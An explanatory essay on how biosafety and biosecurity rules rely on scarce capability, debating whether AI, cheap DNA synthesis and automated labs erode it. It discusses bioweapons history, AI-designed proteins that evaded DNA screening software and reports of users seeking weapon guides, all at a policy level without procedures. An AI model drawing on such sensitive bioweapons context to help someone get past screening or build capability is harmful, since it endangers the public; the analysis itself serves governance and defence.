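# Do biosafety and biosecurity rules still fit when dangerous biological capability is more widely available?

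## How biosafety and biosecurity rules work, and the scarcity they rely on

Hospitals, universities, companies and governments keep and study microbes and toxins that can sicken people, livestock and crops. They do this to diagnose disease, make vaccines and learn how infections spread. Laws, technical guidance, funding conditions and treaties govern this work to stop dangerous material from escaping by accident and to stop anyone from taking or making it to do harm. Much of the present system took shape between 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, and 2004, when the UN Security Council ordered every state to keep such weapons out of terrorists' hands. The drafters could largely assume that few people had the skill, facilities and materials to cause biological harm on a large scale. Artificial intelligence, cheap made-to-order DNA and laboratory robots have cast doubt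 on that assumption and on the rules that rely on it.

*Biosafety* means measures that prevent accidental exposure to, or release of, dangerous biological material. *Biosecurity* means measures that prevent its theft, misuse or deliberate release. (Farmers and ecologists also use "biosecurity" to mean keeping out pests and invasive species, which is a different subject.) The two overlap heavily. A locked door, for example, protects visitors from infection and also helps prevent theft. A diagram in the World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) assigns only protective equipment, engineering controls and operating procedures to biosafety alone, and only information security, staff reliability, codes of conduct and the weighing of risks against benefits to biosecurity alone. It places everything else under both: inventories, restricted access, training, incident reports,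 transport and waste.

Biosafety procedures protect workers who might have an accident, such as pricking a finger, and who want the procedures to succeed. Biosecurity measures also have to stop a worker who wants to steal the material and may know the safety procedures better than anyone else in the building.

### Five things the rules control

For decades, laboratory biosafety guidance used two four-step scales. Risk groups classified microbes, from group 1, which are unlikely to cause disease, to group 4, which cause serious disease, spread readily and usually have no effective treatment. Biosafety levels (BSL) classified laboratories by the protection they give to workers, the public and the environment, from BSL-1, roughly a teaching bench, to BSL-4, a sealed suite for the most dangerous work. Many users assumed that the two scales matched, so that a group 3 microbe always required a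 BSL-3 laboratory. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) calls this a misconception. In its example, a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood. The likelihood of contact depends on the procedure, the equipment and the competence of the person handling the vial.

The manual first came out in 1983, and many countries have based their own codes of practice on it. It now starts from a risk assessment. A laboratory gathers facts about the agent and the planned work, estimates how likely an exposure or release is and how bad it would be, chooses controls, applies them and later reviews them. All work must meet core requirements. Riskier work needs heightened controls, and work where a failure could be catastrophic needs maximum containment. The old levels are still used in many national rules and in everyday speech.

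Guidance like the manual's becomes binding only when national authorities write it into law or licence conditions. National inspectors then enforce it, in countries that have them. WHO notes that some countries have detailed legislation while others lack regulatory guidance on the subject. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 countries, add some pressure by requiring governments to report on their own biosafety and biosecurity every year, though governments may decline an outside evaluation.

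Every step of this scheme depends on an institution with a manager who pays for the controls, a biosafety officer, a review committee and trained staff. Training matters most, because a review cited by WHO found that human factors, rather than equipment failures, caused most recent laboratory infections. Someone working in a garage has no review committee and perhaps no training. WHO observed in 2024 that the purchase and use of genetic engineering kits was largely unregulated, and that do-it-yourself biologists could run experiments with basic equipment and no institutional supervision. Many of their groups follow voluntary codes, which offer some protection but much less than inspections.

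US law adds controls for particular pathogens and toxins, called *select agents*, which only registered facilities and vetted people may possess, use or transfer. Examples include the microbes that cause anthrax and foot-and-mouth disease. This is a *list-based rule*, meaning it applies to named agents, sequences or equipment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which began in 2003. The FBI runs an electronic records check on each applicant. At the end of 2024, the program had 230 registered entities and 8,902 approved individuals. Program staff carried out 196 inspections that year. They can suspend or revoke a registration, refer a facility for possible fines, or notify the FBI of a possible crime. In 2024 they suspended or revoked no registrations and passed 14 matters to the FBI.

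The Program reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died from select agent work in a regulated laboratory, and that no illness has been reported among the general public. This is a good record, but it covers only regulated laboratories. The Program has no authority over pathogens that are not on its list or laboratories in other countries, and it can inspect an unregistered holder only after someone has found it.

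The vetting and the paperwork have limits too. The records check screens for legal grounds for exclusion, so a clean record is weak evidence of good intent. Of the 18 people barred in 2024, the largest group, seven, were in the United States unlawfully. An inventory of microbes also cannot work like an inventory of uranium. WHO points out that many dangerous agents occur in nature, that laboratories may hold them in tiny quantities, and that some copy themselves, so a count is hard to trust. The scheme is workable because it covers fewer than nine thousand people, few enough for a government office to check one by one.

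Governments control equipment mainly when it crosses a border. The Australia Group is an informal group of governments that agree on which goods could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and should therefore need an export licence. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) traces its origins to a UN investigation of alleged chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war, which revealed that some of the precursors and equipment had come from western states. The group began with fifteen participants in 1985 and extended its scope to biological weapons in 1991. At the time of its June 2026 meeting, its participants were 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group, 2026).

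Three of the Australia Group's five common lists cover biology: human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens, and equipment. The *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) includes complete high-containment laboratories and fermenters, the vessels in which microbes grow in bulk. Lists can become outdated even when the goods on them change slowly. This one still defines high-containment laboratories by the levels in WHO's 2004 manual, although WHO moved to risk assessment in its 2020 edition.

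These rules become law only when a government enacts them. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), each government makes its own decision on each licence, considering factors such as the buyer's record, the stated use and the risk that the goods will reach terrorists. A "catch-all" clause extends licensing to unlisted goods when the authorities have told the exporter that the goods may be meant for a weapon. A "no undercut" rule requires a participant to consult before selling a customer essentially the same item that another participant has refused to sell.

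Australia Group export controls do not cover sales inside a country or exports from countries that neither take part in the group nor copy its lists. Brockmann notes that Russia is not a participant. But the Australia Group reports that many non-participants use its lists, and Albania and Montenegro formally adhered in 2025, the first countries to do so in ten years. Export licensing is based on the assumption that a weapons programme needs specialised goods it cannot easily make at home, and must therefore reveal itself to a supplier. This assumption holds for a high-containment laboratory, but less well for knowledge, software or a small machine that any university might order.

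Research funders have a simpler way to control research, which is to attach conditions to their grants. These bind whoever accepts the grant, and the funder enforces them by withholding the next one. Funders' control matters most for *dual-use research*, which is done for a good purpose but could produce results that help someone cause harm. WHO recommends that an institution's biosafety committee weigh the expected benefits of such a project against its risks, then decide with the funder, after consulting the lead scientist, whether it should go ahead. The United States has long relied on grant conditions, and it issued a new policy on risky research in July 2026.

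Grant conditions do not bind people who do not need the grant. *Insights in biosafety and biosecurity 2024/2025*, an editorial by Pillai, Morse and Bakanidze (2026), relays a warning from Morse's own article that more dual-use research now takes place outside traditional government-funded systems. It also summarises a survey of 541 respondents in the United States, in which public institutions reviewed more experiments beyond the formal scope of US policy than for-profit companies did. This suggests that there is less oversight where no funder asks for it, though it does not show that companies are careless. Rules enforced through funding depend on risky experiments being expensive, because the people who pay for them can then anticipate most of them.

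The last set of rules binds states. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, nor weapons or equipment designed to deliver them. The ban depends on purpose, so the treaty has no list of agents to go out of date. According to WHO, the Convention had 185 parties as of 2024, and four more states had signed without becoming parties. Since 1987 parties have also agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, outbreaks, biodefence work and vaccine plants, although the Convention provides no mandate to verify them. If a UN member state reports an alleged attack, the Secretary-General can send experts to investigate.

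A treaty between governments does not by itself bind private individuals. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, addresses this gap by forbidding states to support private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and by requiring them to pass and enforce laws that keep such weapons from those groups. A UN committee supports the work, but each state's own courts, customs officers and police enforce the laws. A weak state may therefore fail to stop such groups, whatever it has signed. Governments were already worried about small groups in 2004, and they responded by making states responsible for the people and laboratories on their territory. This works as long as a state can find them.

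### The scarcity assumption

All five kinds of rule deal with much the same kind of dangerous work. It happens in a limited number of places that an official could visit, and the people who do it have years of training and depend on an institution for equipment, materials and wages. *The scarcity assumption* is the premise that few people have the skill, facilities and materials to cause large-scale biological harm. Where it holds, a government can monitor a few thousand specialists and leave most of the population alone.

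The scarcity these rules rely on was always a matter of degree. Pillai and colleagues list the worldwide growth of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories among the sources of new risk, and AI did not cause that growth. More laboratories mean more trained people and more stored material, which is good for public health but also means there is more to monitor. Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* that traditional security centres on rigidity, control of information and reliability of personnel, and that it struggles once technical knowledge is openly available.

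WHO defines a threat as a malicious intention together with the ability to act on it. With a third term for the chance that an attempt works, the scarcity assumption becomes a product:

expected successful attacks = people with intent × share of them who are able × chance that an attempt succeeds

The formula assumes that each capable person makes one attempt. All the figures below are invented and serve only to show how each term affects the result.

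| People with intent | Share who are able | Expected number of capable actors | Expected successes if 1 attempt in 10 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Suppose that a new technology raises the share of people with the capability from 0.1% to 2%. In a world with 1,000 people of ill intent, the expected number of capable actors rises from 1 to 20. In a world with 10 such people, it rises from 0.01 to 0.2, and the chance that there is at least one capable actor rises from about 1% to about 18%. The expected number grows twentyfold in both worlds, but the smaller one probably still has no capable actor.

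This is why analysts who agree about a technology can disagree about the danger. Those who think ill intent is fairly common focus on capability, because when more people are able to cause mass harm, some of them will also want to. Those who think ill intent is very rare focus on intent. They would be alarmed if the number of people with ill intent grew from ten to a thousand, and they think the useful work is finding the ten. In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) argue that motive increasingly becomes the deciding factor as barriers of skill and resources fall. This is true in the extreme case, because if everyone were able to cause mass harm, only intent and the chance of success would be left in the formula. The dispute is hard to settle with data because people who want to cause mass harm seldom reveal it, which makes them hard to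 count.

The formula treats its terms as independent, but they may not be. The people who want to cause such harm could be less skilled than the average biologist, or more persistent, and a tool that makes an attack look easy might tempt people who would otherwise never have considered one. The formula also has no term for the size of the harm. It counts an attack that sickens a dozen people the same as one that starts a pandemic, so the table would not show the effect of a technology that made the worst case worse.

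Even so, it shows which terms the existing rules affect. Registers, export licences, access controls and grant conditions all hold down the able share by keeping materials, equipment and places to work away from most people. Vetting addresses intent, but only as far as a records check can. Little in the five sets of rules reduces the harm from a successful attempt. If the able share rises for reasons the rules don't address, either the rules have to cover more or something else has to lower the other terms.

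Four changes are said to be raising the share of people able to cause harm. General-purpose AI, such as chatbots and agents, may pass on expertise that a person once had to get from a teacher or colleague. Biological AI tools are trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological systems. Sabra and colleagues describe language models as lowering the barrier to entry and design tools as raising what a user can achieve once past it. The second effect bears on how much harm each person could do, which the share of able people does not measure. DNA synthesis has become cheaper and faster, and some of it has moved from suppliers to machines in the user's own laboratory, which WHO described in 2024 as subject to little or no regulation. A US policy of November 2026 deals with the screening of orders. Automated laboratories could replace some of the trained hands.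 Sabra and colleagues cite BioMARS, a system that combines language and vision models with modular robots to design, plan and carry out biological experiments. They find strong consensus among researchers that these risks exist, but only moderate agreement on how close the field is to catastrophic misuse.

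## The view that practical skill still limits who can cause harm

Some scholars of past weapons programmes doubt that the share of people able to cause mass harm has grown much. They argue that the main obstacle was always getting living organisms to behave as intended, rather than obtaining information or materials. People learn this skill slowly, at the bench, from others who already have it. If these scholars are right, rules that concentrate on laboratories and trained staff still cover most of the people able to cause mass harm, and a chatbot that explains a procedure well adds less risk than it seems to.

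The fullest statement of the case is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University. She interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, working with Kathleen Vogel. In a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that analysts wrongly applied a model from nuclear weapons to biological ones. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get, so it makes sense to watch the material. Analysts saw that much of the material and equipment for biological weapons was on general sale, and concluded that the weapons must be easy to make. She thinks they should have asked what else was stopping people from making them.

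### Why instructions are not enough

Her answer is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill gained by doing and working with others, which written instructions do not fully convey. Experienced biologists will say that a dish of cells looks happy but be unable to explain what they saw. Often they don't know that they have this knowledge, so they leave it out when they write a procedure. Living material makes the problem worse because it responds to humidity, the local water and how a particular person handles it. Skill with one microbe also transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails and switches agents may have to start again.

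In a well-known example from 2002, American researchers announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and some commentators feared that they had given terrorists a blueprint. Vogel talked to the scientists and, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, found that the work depended on one low-tech preparation. Students learn about it in class, but only some people in that laboratory did it well. A visiting researcher from Belgium spent about a year there learning it but could not repeat it after he returned home, possibly because the water was different.

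Another of her examples comes from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire that western laboratories could not match, and some westerners assumed the numbers were made up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Russian visitor showed a British team how he made the measurements. The sapphire hung from a thread, which the Russians greased with oil from their own skin. Even after watching him, the British needed about a year to get the same results.

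Some of this knowledge is spread across the members of a team, and it fades when the team breaks up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this is why secrecy does so much damage to weapons programmes. A hidden programme keeps its staff in separate groups, so a scientist who is stuck may not know that someone else has solved the problem. It also promotes people for loyalty rather than expertise, as in South Africa's programme, where a dentist ran one facility.

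On this view, the Biological Weapons Convention deserves more credit than it usually gets. It has no inspectors, but by outlawing biological weapons programmes it pushes them into hiding, where they work badly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley still wants a formal verification system, because the prospect of an inspection would disrupt a hidden programme further. She also criticises governments for counting equipment and materials when they should be looking at who knows what and how well those people can work together.

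### The Soviet programme, Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Much of the evidence for the tacit-knowledge argument comes from the Soviet Union, which had one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. In the 1970s it staffed a new institute, Vector, with leading virologists from Novosibirsk. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with trainers from another Soviet facility. Veterans of the American programme, who had no such trainers, told her they had needed about two decades. In another case, a Soviet institute sent a second one a sample of a weapon it had developed and 400 pages of documentation. The second institute tried for two years to reproduce the weapon and failed. The original developers then came to help in person, but the work still took three more years, and the resulting product differed from the original.

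But the programme did produce weapons. In her introduction to a published debate on the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, 2016), Lynn Eden notes that the programme made anthrax bacteria by the hundreds of tons. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who otherwise praises the book, points to the accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which he writes might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the town. At that time, the Soviet military was still struggling to make a weapon it was satisfied with. Hymans infers that killing large numbers of people may be easier than meeting an army's requirements for precision, predictable effects and the safety of its own troops.

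Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Sverdlovsk was an accident with an unfinished product, and that she counts something as a weapon only if it causes mass casualties when delivered. That clarifies her definition but doesn't resolve Hymans's worry that a programme can fail by military standards and still be a catastrophe for the people living nearby.

Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thinks the Soviet programme was too dysfunctional to be a fair test of how useful genetic engineering is for making biological weapons. The programme spent its last twenty years trying and failing to produce weapons from genetically engineered agents.

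Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. It had money, premises and years in which it was largely left alone, but it failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that its biological staff had almost no relevant training, and that the group lost some of the skill it did have when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. This is good evidence that money and determination don't make up for missing expertise, but weaker evidence about what a competent group could do. A podcast interviewer raised with her the worry that the next group might be better managed. She has also acknowledged that Aum is the only terrorist group in her book, and that it operated more like a state than most such groups do.

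The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, had sent them. Ivins had died in 2008, before any trial, and a National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the attribution is correct, the attacker had decades of experience and authorised access to the material, which fits the tacit-knowledge argument. But he would also have worked without a team, and inside a government laboratory, where the rules are strictest. A long-serving government scientist would probably have passed today's records check for select agent work. If skill is scarce, the main risk comes from the people who have it, and most of them already have authorised access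 to laboratories.

### What the National Academies found about AI design tools

These histories are old, so people who hold this view also rely on a recent technical assessment, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, asked a committee of experts what biological AI tools add to the risk. The committee found that existing tools could design toxins, but that the harm would probably stay local. It found that tools might predict a few specific features related to how severe a disease a microbe causes, but that the data were too limited and the biology too complicated for them to do much more. It also found that no existing tool could design a virus from scratch, and it knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

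The committee also concluded that AI tools do not necessarily make it easier to produce and test a design. It called physical production "a significant bottleneck and barrier", though it expected that better automated laboratories might reduce it. This fits well with the tacit-knowledge argument but covers only part of the question, because the committee concentrated on specialised biological tools, and a beginner is more likely to ask a chatbot for help.

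The Academies have not published a revised edition. In September, Kearney's *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (2026) still referred readers to the 2025 work. A new National Academies study in progress, *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents*, deals mainly with vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures. The agenda for a related workshop in August, the National Academy of Medicine's *Preparing for a Future of AI-Enabled Biology* (2026), includes among the remaining uncertainties what is really new and which concerns are overstated.

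The finding about viruses is now dated, however. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe an experiment in which AI models wrote complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of them worked. The models started from a known phage, and later work suggested that they succeed only fairly close to known sequences, so it is debatable whether this counts as designing a virus from scratch. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that AI-made viruses are a reason to build defences before the evidence of danger becomes undeniable. The 2025 conclusion should now be narrowed to say that AI can help design some working viruses, but nobody has shown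 that it can design one that would cause a human epidemic.

*From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) comes closest to an update of the 2025 study, since two of its three authors work for the Academies. They report that AI agents, genome-scale models and self-driving laboratories have since gone from prospects to early demonstrations. They still regard building and testing as a bottleneck, but they think agents may lower the tacit-knowledge barrier by turning a broad goal into a series of workable steps.

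### Scarce intent and loud warnings

A second argument for the present system is that very few people want to use biological weapons. Philip Egert points out in the debate on the book that terrorists have cheaper and faster methods that they already know will work. Biological weapons are slow and hard to control, and they may harm the user. Adalja (2015) recalls in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that in 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one. No mass-casualty biological attack came. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley remembers similar alarm about the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and says that ten years later scientists were still learning how it worked.

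The absence of attacks does not show whether people lacked the skill or the intent. The difference matters because AI may spread skill, but there is no obvious reason it would spread intent. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone. If even a small fraction of these graduates could cause mass harm and wanted to, there should have been more attempts by now. So either a biology degree falls well short of what an attacker needs, or extremely few people who have one want to attack. Both explanations are reassuring about the past, but only the second would remain so if AI supplied the missing skill.

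Rules based on intent would need a way to observe it. In September 2026, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, discussed new misuse reports from AI companies in the group's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Anthropic had tried to judge users' intentions from signs such as the pathogen involved, the user's institution and any attempt to hide an identity or location. Paxton thinks almost nothing can be learned about users' intent from their use of a biological tool.

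Warnings could also increase the number of people who intend to cause harm. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, as saying that the group had considered biological weapons because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, came to suspect that American talk of easy bioweapons was a trick to make terrorists waste their time. An article of hers, summarised in the Pandora Report's *Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Bioweapons Proliferation*, makes a similar argument about spending, that current biodefence efforts do more to persuade people to seek such weapons than to dissuade them.

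Paxton applies similar reasoning to states, though he focuses more on perceptions than on capability. American politicians and AI executives talk about keeping China away from a technology that some of them think could end humanity. Chinese leaders may take that as a threat, even if Washington tries to reassure them, and could become suspicious of American intentions in biology too. Each side would then see the other's precautions as preparation for an attack. Paxton offers this theory of how rivals behave as a possibility, and doesn't claim that China has changed its policy.

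The evidence that warnings attract terrorists is also thin, resting largely on one man's statement. Warnings are useful too, because governments rarely pay for defences against a danger nobody has described to them. Officials should still avoid saying that these weapons are easy to make, especially when they don't know that to be true.

### A small record, from before expert help on demand

The obvious weakness of the historical argument is that it rests on few cases. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book covers five programmes, all from the twentieth century. By her definition, two of them, the American and the Soviet, produced weapons. The other three failed, but they were badly run, so they are weak evidence about what a small, competent group could do. Nobody in any of the five programmes could describe a failed experiment to an AI system and get an expert-level answer at any hour.

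In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual describes. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but think the simplest route to serious misuse may not require it.

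Their argument depends mostly on that last claim. Many students and amateurs have basic laboratory skills, but that doesn't show that those skills are enough. The five-year delays at Soviet institutes suggest that they weren't enough for what the Soviet military wanted, though as Hymans noted, an attacker might settle for much less.

Researchers also disagree about what AI can pass on. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that text conveys only what someone has put into words, and that users need enough expertise to notice when a tool is wrong. Her example was an early version of ChatGPT that invented quotations, but models have improved so much since then that it is now weak evidence. She also doubted that a machine could judge the health of cells, but Chan and colleagues report that the robotic system BioMARS can now detect errors in procedures and do routine cell culture about as well as people can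 by hand. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) goes further and concludes that language models can give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. However, when Chan and colleagues reviewed the controlled studies, they found that AI had helped mainly with digital tasks and that hands-on skill remained a substantial barrier.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has named one development that would change the minds of people who hold this view: a technology that made organisms behave predictably, both in the laboratory and once released. Her argument implies that two other results should also count heavily. One would be beginners completing a long and unfamiliar biological project with AI help and no human teacher. The other would be a laboratory reproducing another's difficult work from documents and AI advice alone, which the Soviet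 institute could not do with its 400 pages. Researchers could test both with harmless organisms.

The National Academies committee, whose findings some people rely on for this view, recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which a particular dataset or capability prompts a fresh look at the risk. One trigger is data that clearly link the genetic sequences of viruses to the severity of disease. Another is a model that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. The phage experiment comes close to meeting this second trigger, depending on how much weight one gives to "predictably". Luhachack and colleagues add AI agents that can order materials or control instruments, and automated laboratories that shorten the cycle of building and testing. They caution that their examples are not validated thresholds. Without agreed thresholds, someone who believes that skill still protects us can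 accept each new result and say that skill is still a barrier at a later step.

Anyone who relies on few people wanting to cause harm has reason to track attempts, including incompetent ones. According to Paxton, Anthropic's September 2026 report was its first to document misuse that could support bioweapons development, and Google described one user who tried to compile a guide to making a weapon. A handful of cases among more than a billion AI users is consistent with such intent being very rare. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the number of cases kept rising after adjusting for growth in users and better detection.

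## The view that rules built on lists and licensed laboratories no longer fit

Even if practical skill is still scarce, the rules may be controlling the wrong things. Most biosecurity rules apply to named microbes, sequences and equipment, or to the laboratories that hold them. Some researchers argue that the ability to do harm increasingly comes from general tools that are not on any list. In their view, longer lists would not help much, because the problem is relying on lists at all. They want *capability-based rules*, which apply to what a piece of work, tool or facility could produce, whether or not it is listed.

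### Why regulators chose lists

Hofman-Bang, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, trace the lists to the state weapons programmes of the twentieth century. Those programmes used a fairly small set of agents in specialised facilities, so regulators listed the agents and equipment and licensed the facilities. Denmark, where the four authors work at the national biosecurity centre, still bases its controls on the Australia Group's list. Hofman-Bang and colleagues think the approach worked, partly because the need for tacit knowledge added a second layer of protection. Iraq, for example, produced agents in bulk but struggled to spread them reliably. But they argue that the dangerous potential once lay in rare pathogens and a few defence programmes and now also arises in everyday work on vaccines, enzymes and materials, which governments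 would find hard to restrict.

Doubts about lists predate today's AI models. The National Academies, in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), warned the US Department of Defense that strategies based on lists, including the select agent list, "will be insufficient" for managing the risks of synthetic biology, though they still saw merit in controlling access to physical materials. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists*, find lists of named organisms both too specific and too ambiguous for many of their uses. Using such lists means relying on an organism's name to judge what it can do.

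A species name is often a poor guide to whether an organism is dangerous. Most strains of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* are harmless, but after scientists identified strains that make toxins, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its rules to include them. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017) gives this example and also describes how regulators had to add a definition of Newcastle disease virus, which infects poultry, based on its characteristics. The US list therefore already contains at least one small capability-based rule.

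### Complying with every rule while the risk grows

AI makes an agent's name a less reliable guide to what it does. Greenbaum (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*, argues that a guideline built around named sequences is in a sense obsolete once a model can design an unlisted equivalent. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (2026) points out that export and synthesis controls rely almost entirely on resemblance to known agents, which designed proteins may lack. The laboratory evidence is more reassuring. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, report that researchers used AI to design proteins that screening software missed, but that the software could be patched and the proteins were not active enough when tested. These results show a weakness in the lists, but not that anyone has exploited it to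 make a working weapon.

Licensing has a similar gap. Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026) find in *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* that US rules concentrate on the infectious microbes a laboratory handles and stores, so a facility with advanced equipment but no regulated materials on site falls outside the biosecurity rules. They use the term *latent capability* for what such a facility could produce if someone took control of it. After interviewing 21 specialists, including people who run automated laboratories, they judge that most current facilities could not do serious harm. They add that nobody has formally evaluated this and that capabilities may advance faster than expected.

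Work also now moves between organisations. One company may train a model, another may use it to design a protein, a supplier may make the DNA, and a *cloud laboratory* may run experiments that customers submit over the internet. Holko (2026), in *Toward relational biosecurity*, calls the danger *compositional risk*, meaning risk that comes from how parts interact. Each company can manage its own risks sensibly and follow its own rules, yet the combined result can be one that anyone who saw the whole would consider unsafe. When one university does all the work, its biosafety committee can at least ask to see the entire project. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) likewise argues that oversight has often examined pieces of the chain, and that biological AI requires review of all of it. Holko concedes that demonstrations of this kind of failure are still emerging, so the argument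 rests mainly on what the tools can do.

If these arguments are right, a government could enforce its lists perfectly and still lose control of the risk. Registered laboratories would pass their inspections, exporters would have their licences, and compliance figures would look as good as ever, while more people became able to do harm with tools outside the inspectors' authority.

Specialists can accept this view without expecting an attack soon. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Participants said that oversight designed for slower, more centralised science was struggling to keep up. They also reasoned that making a usable biological weapon would probably remain too hard for individuals and small apocalyptic groups, even with AI. Gaps in the rules would matter much more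 if skill stopped being a barrier.

### What could replace or supplement the lists

Greenbaum's editorial introduces a 2026 series of papers in *Frontiers in Microbiology*. Many of the papers shift the focus of control from named items towards capabilities, workflows and points of access. Greenbaum calls this shift uneven and says that most rules in force still rely on lists. An official would have to find out different things under each approach.

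| Subject of the rule | Question under a list-based rule | Question under a capability-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Which regulated materials does it hold? | What could it make if someone took control of it? |
| Research project | Does it use a named agent? | What could the results enable? |
| DNA order | Does the sequence resemble a listed one? | What would the finished product do? |
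| Biological AI tool | Did its training data include listed pathogens? | Which dangerous tasks could it perform? |

The questions in the right-hand column are harder to answer. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* (Wang, Huot and colleagues, 2026) describes an *evaluation bottleneck*, in which AI can produce new protein designs faster than anyone can assess them. Software cannot reliably predict whether a new protein would be harmful, so a firm answer often requires making it in a laboratory, which is dangerous if the protein is hazardous. An expert can judge a chatbot's answer more easily, by reading it.

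The bottleneck also limits lists, because regulators usually add an agent after learning that it is dangerous. A list can then grow only as fast as people test agents, no matter how many new ones they design.

But an attacker faces the same difficulty. In *Committee Findings and Conclusions*, from a 2010 study of the select agent rules, a National Academies committee considered an entirely novel synthetic weapon implausible, because someone who cannot predict what a genome will do cannot know whether a new one will work. That reasoning still has force, but less than it did, because the AI-written phages showed that researchers can get some working designs without knowing beforehand which ones will succeed. How much protection the bottleneck gives therefore depends on how slow and difficult testing remains, which is one reason automated laboratories matter so much in this debate.

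Luhachack and colleagues propose watching for early signs of new capabilities. They present the National Academies' if-then strategy as a table that pairs each observation with an evaluation and a response. They divide AI-enabled biology into five layers: data, biological models, AI agents, laboratory automation, and public health response. In their view, no single layer determines the risk, and the biggest change may come from connecting several layers, such as a model, an agent, a cloud laboratory, and loosely controlled data.

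One layer consists of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks using other tools. For example, a university might adopt an agent to improve an enzyme for laundry detergent. The indicator is that the agent can turn a broad goal into a series of computing and laboratory steps without human help. This prompts the university to evaluate whether the agent only suggests steps or can also order materials, control instruments and send jobs to a cloud laboratory. If the agent only summarises papers, ordinary guidance on responsible use may be enough.

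If the agent can act in the laboratory, the university restricts the tools it can use and requires a person to approve each outside action. It also keeps logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and an institutional committee reviews the workflow. The university decides how strict to be by considering how severe and reversible the harm could be, how confident it is in the evidence, what the benefits are and who is responsible. A detergent enzyme should face lighter controls than open-ended work with pathogens. The university can take these steps even though neither the enzyme nor the agent is on a list.

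Some of the proposed triggers would speed work up. For example, if AI greatly shortens the time between detecting a pathogen and finding a candidate vaccine or drug, the response is to arrange emergency partnerships and secure computing in advance. But the triggers don't have validated thresholds yet, and Luhachack and colleagues acknowledge that continuous evaluation would cost money and require scarce technical staff.

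Holko would add oversight of the whole workflow to the existing safeguards. Each tool would pass on records of where a design came from and how uncertain its predicted effects are, and someone would check the combined result. That person or body would need to see across all the organisations involved. Holko acknowledges that perhaps nobody can, and suggests that the sectors begin by agreeing on a charter of shared goals and principles. Such a charter would still be far from a rule that inspectors could enforce.

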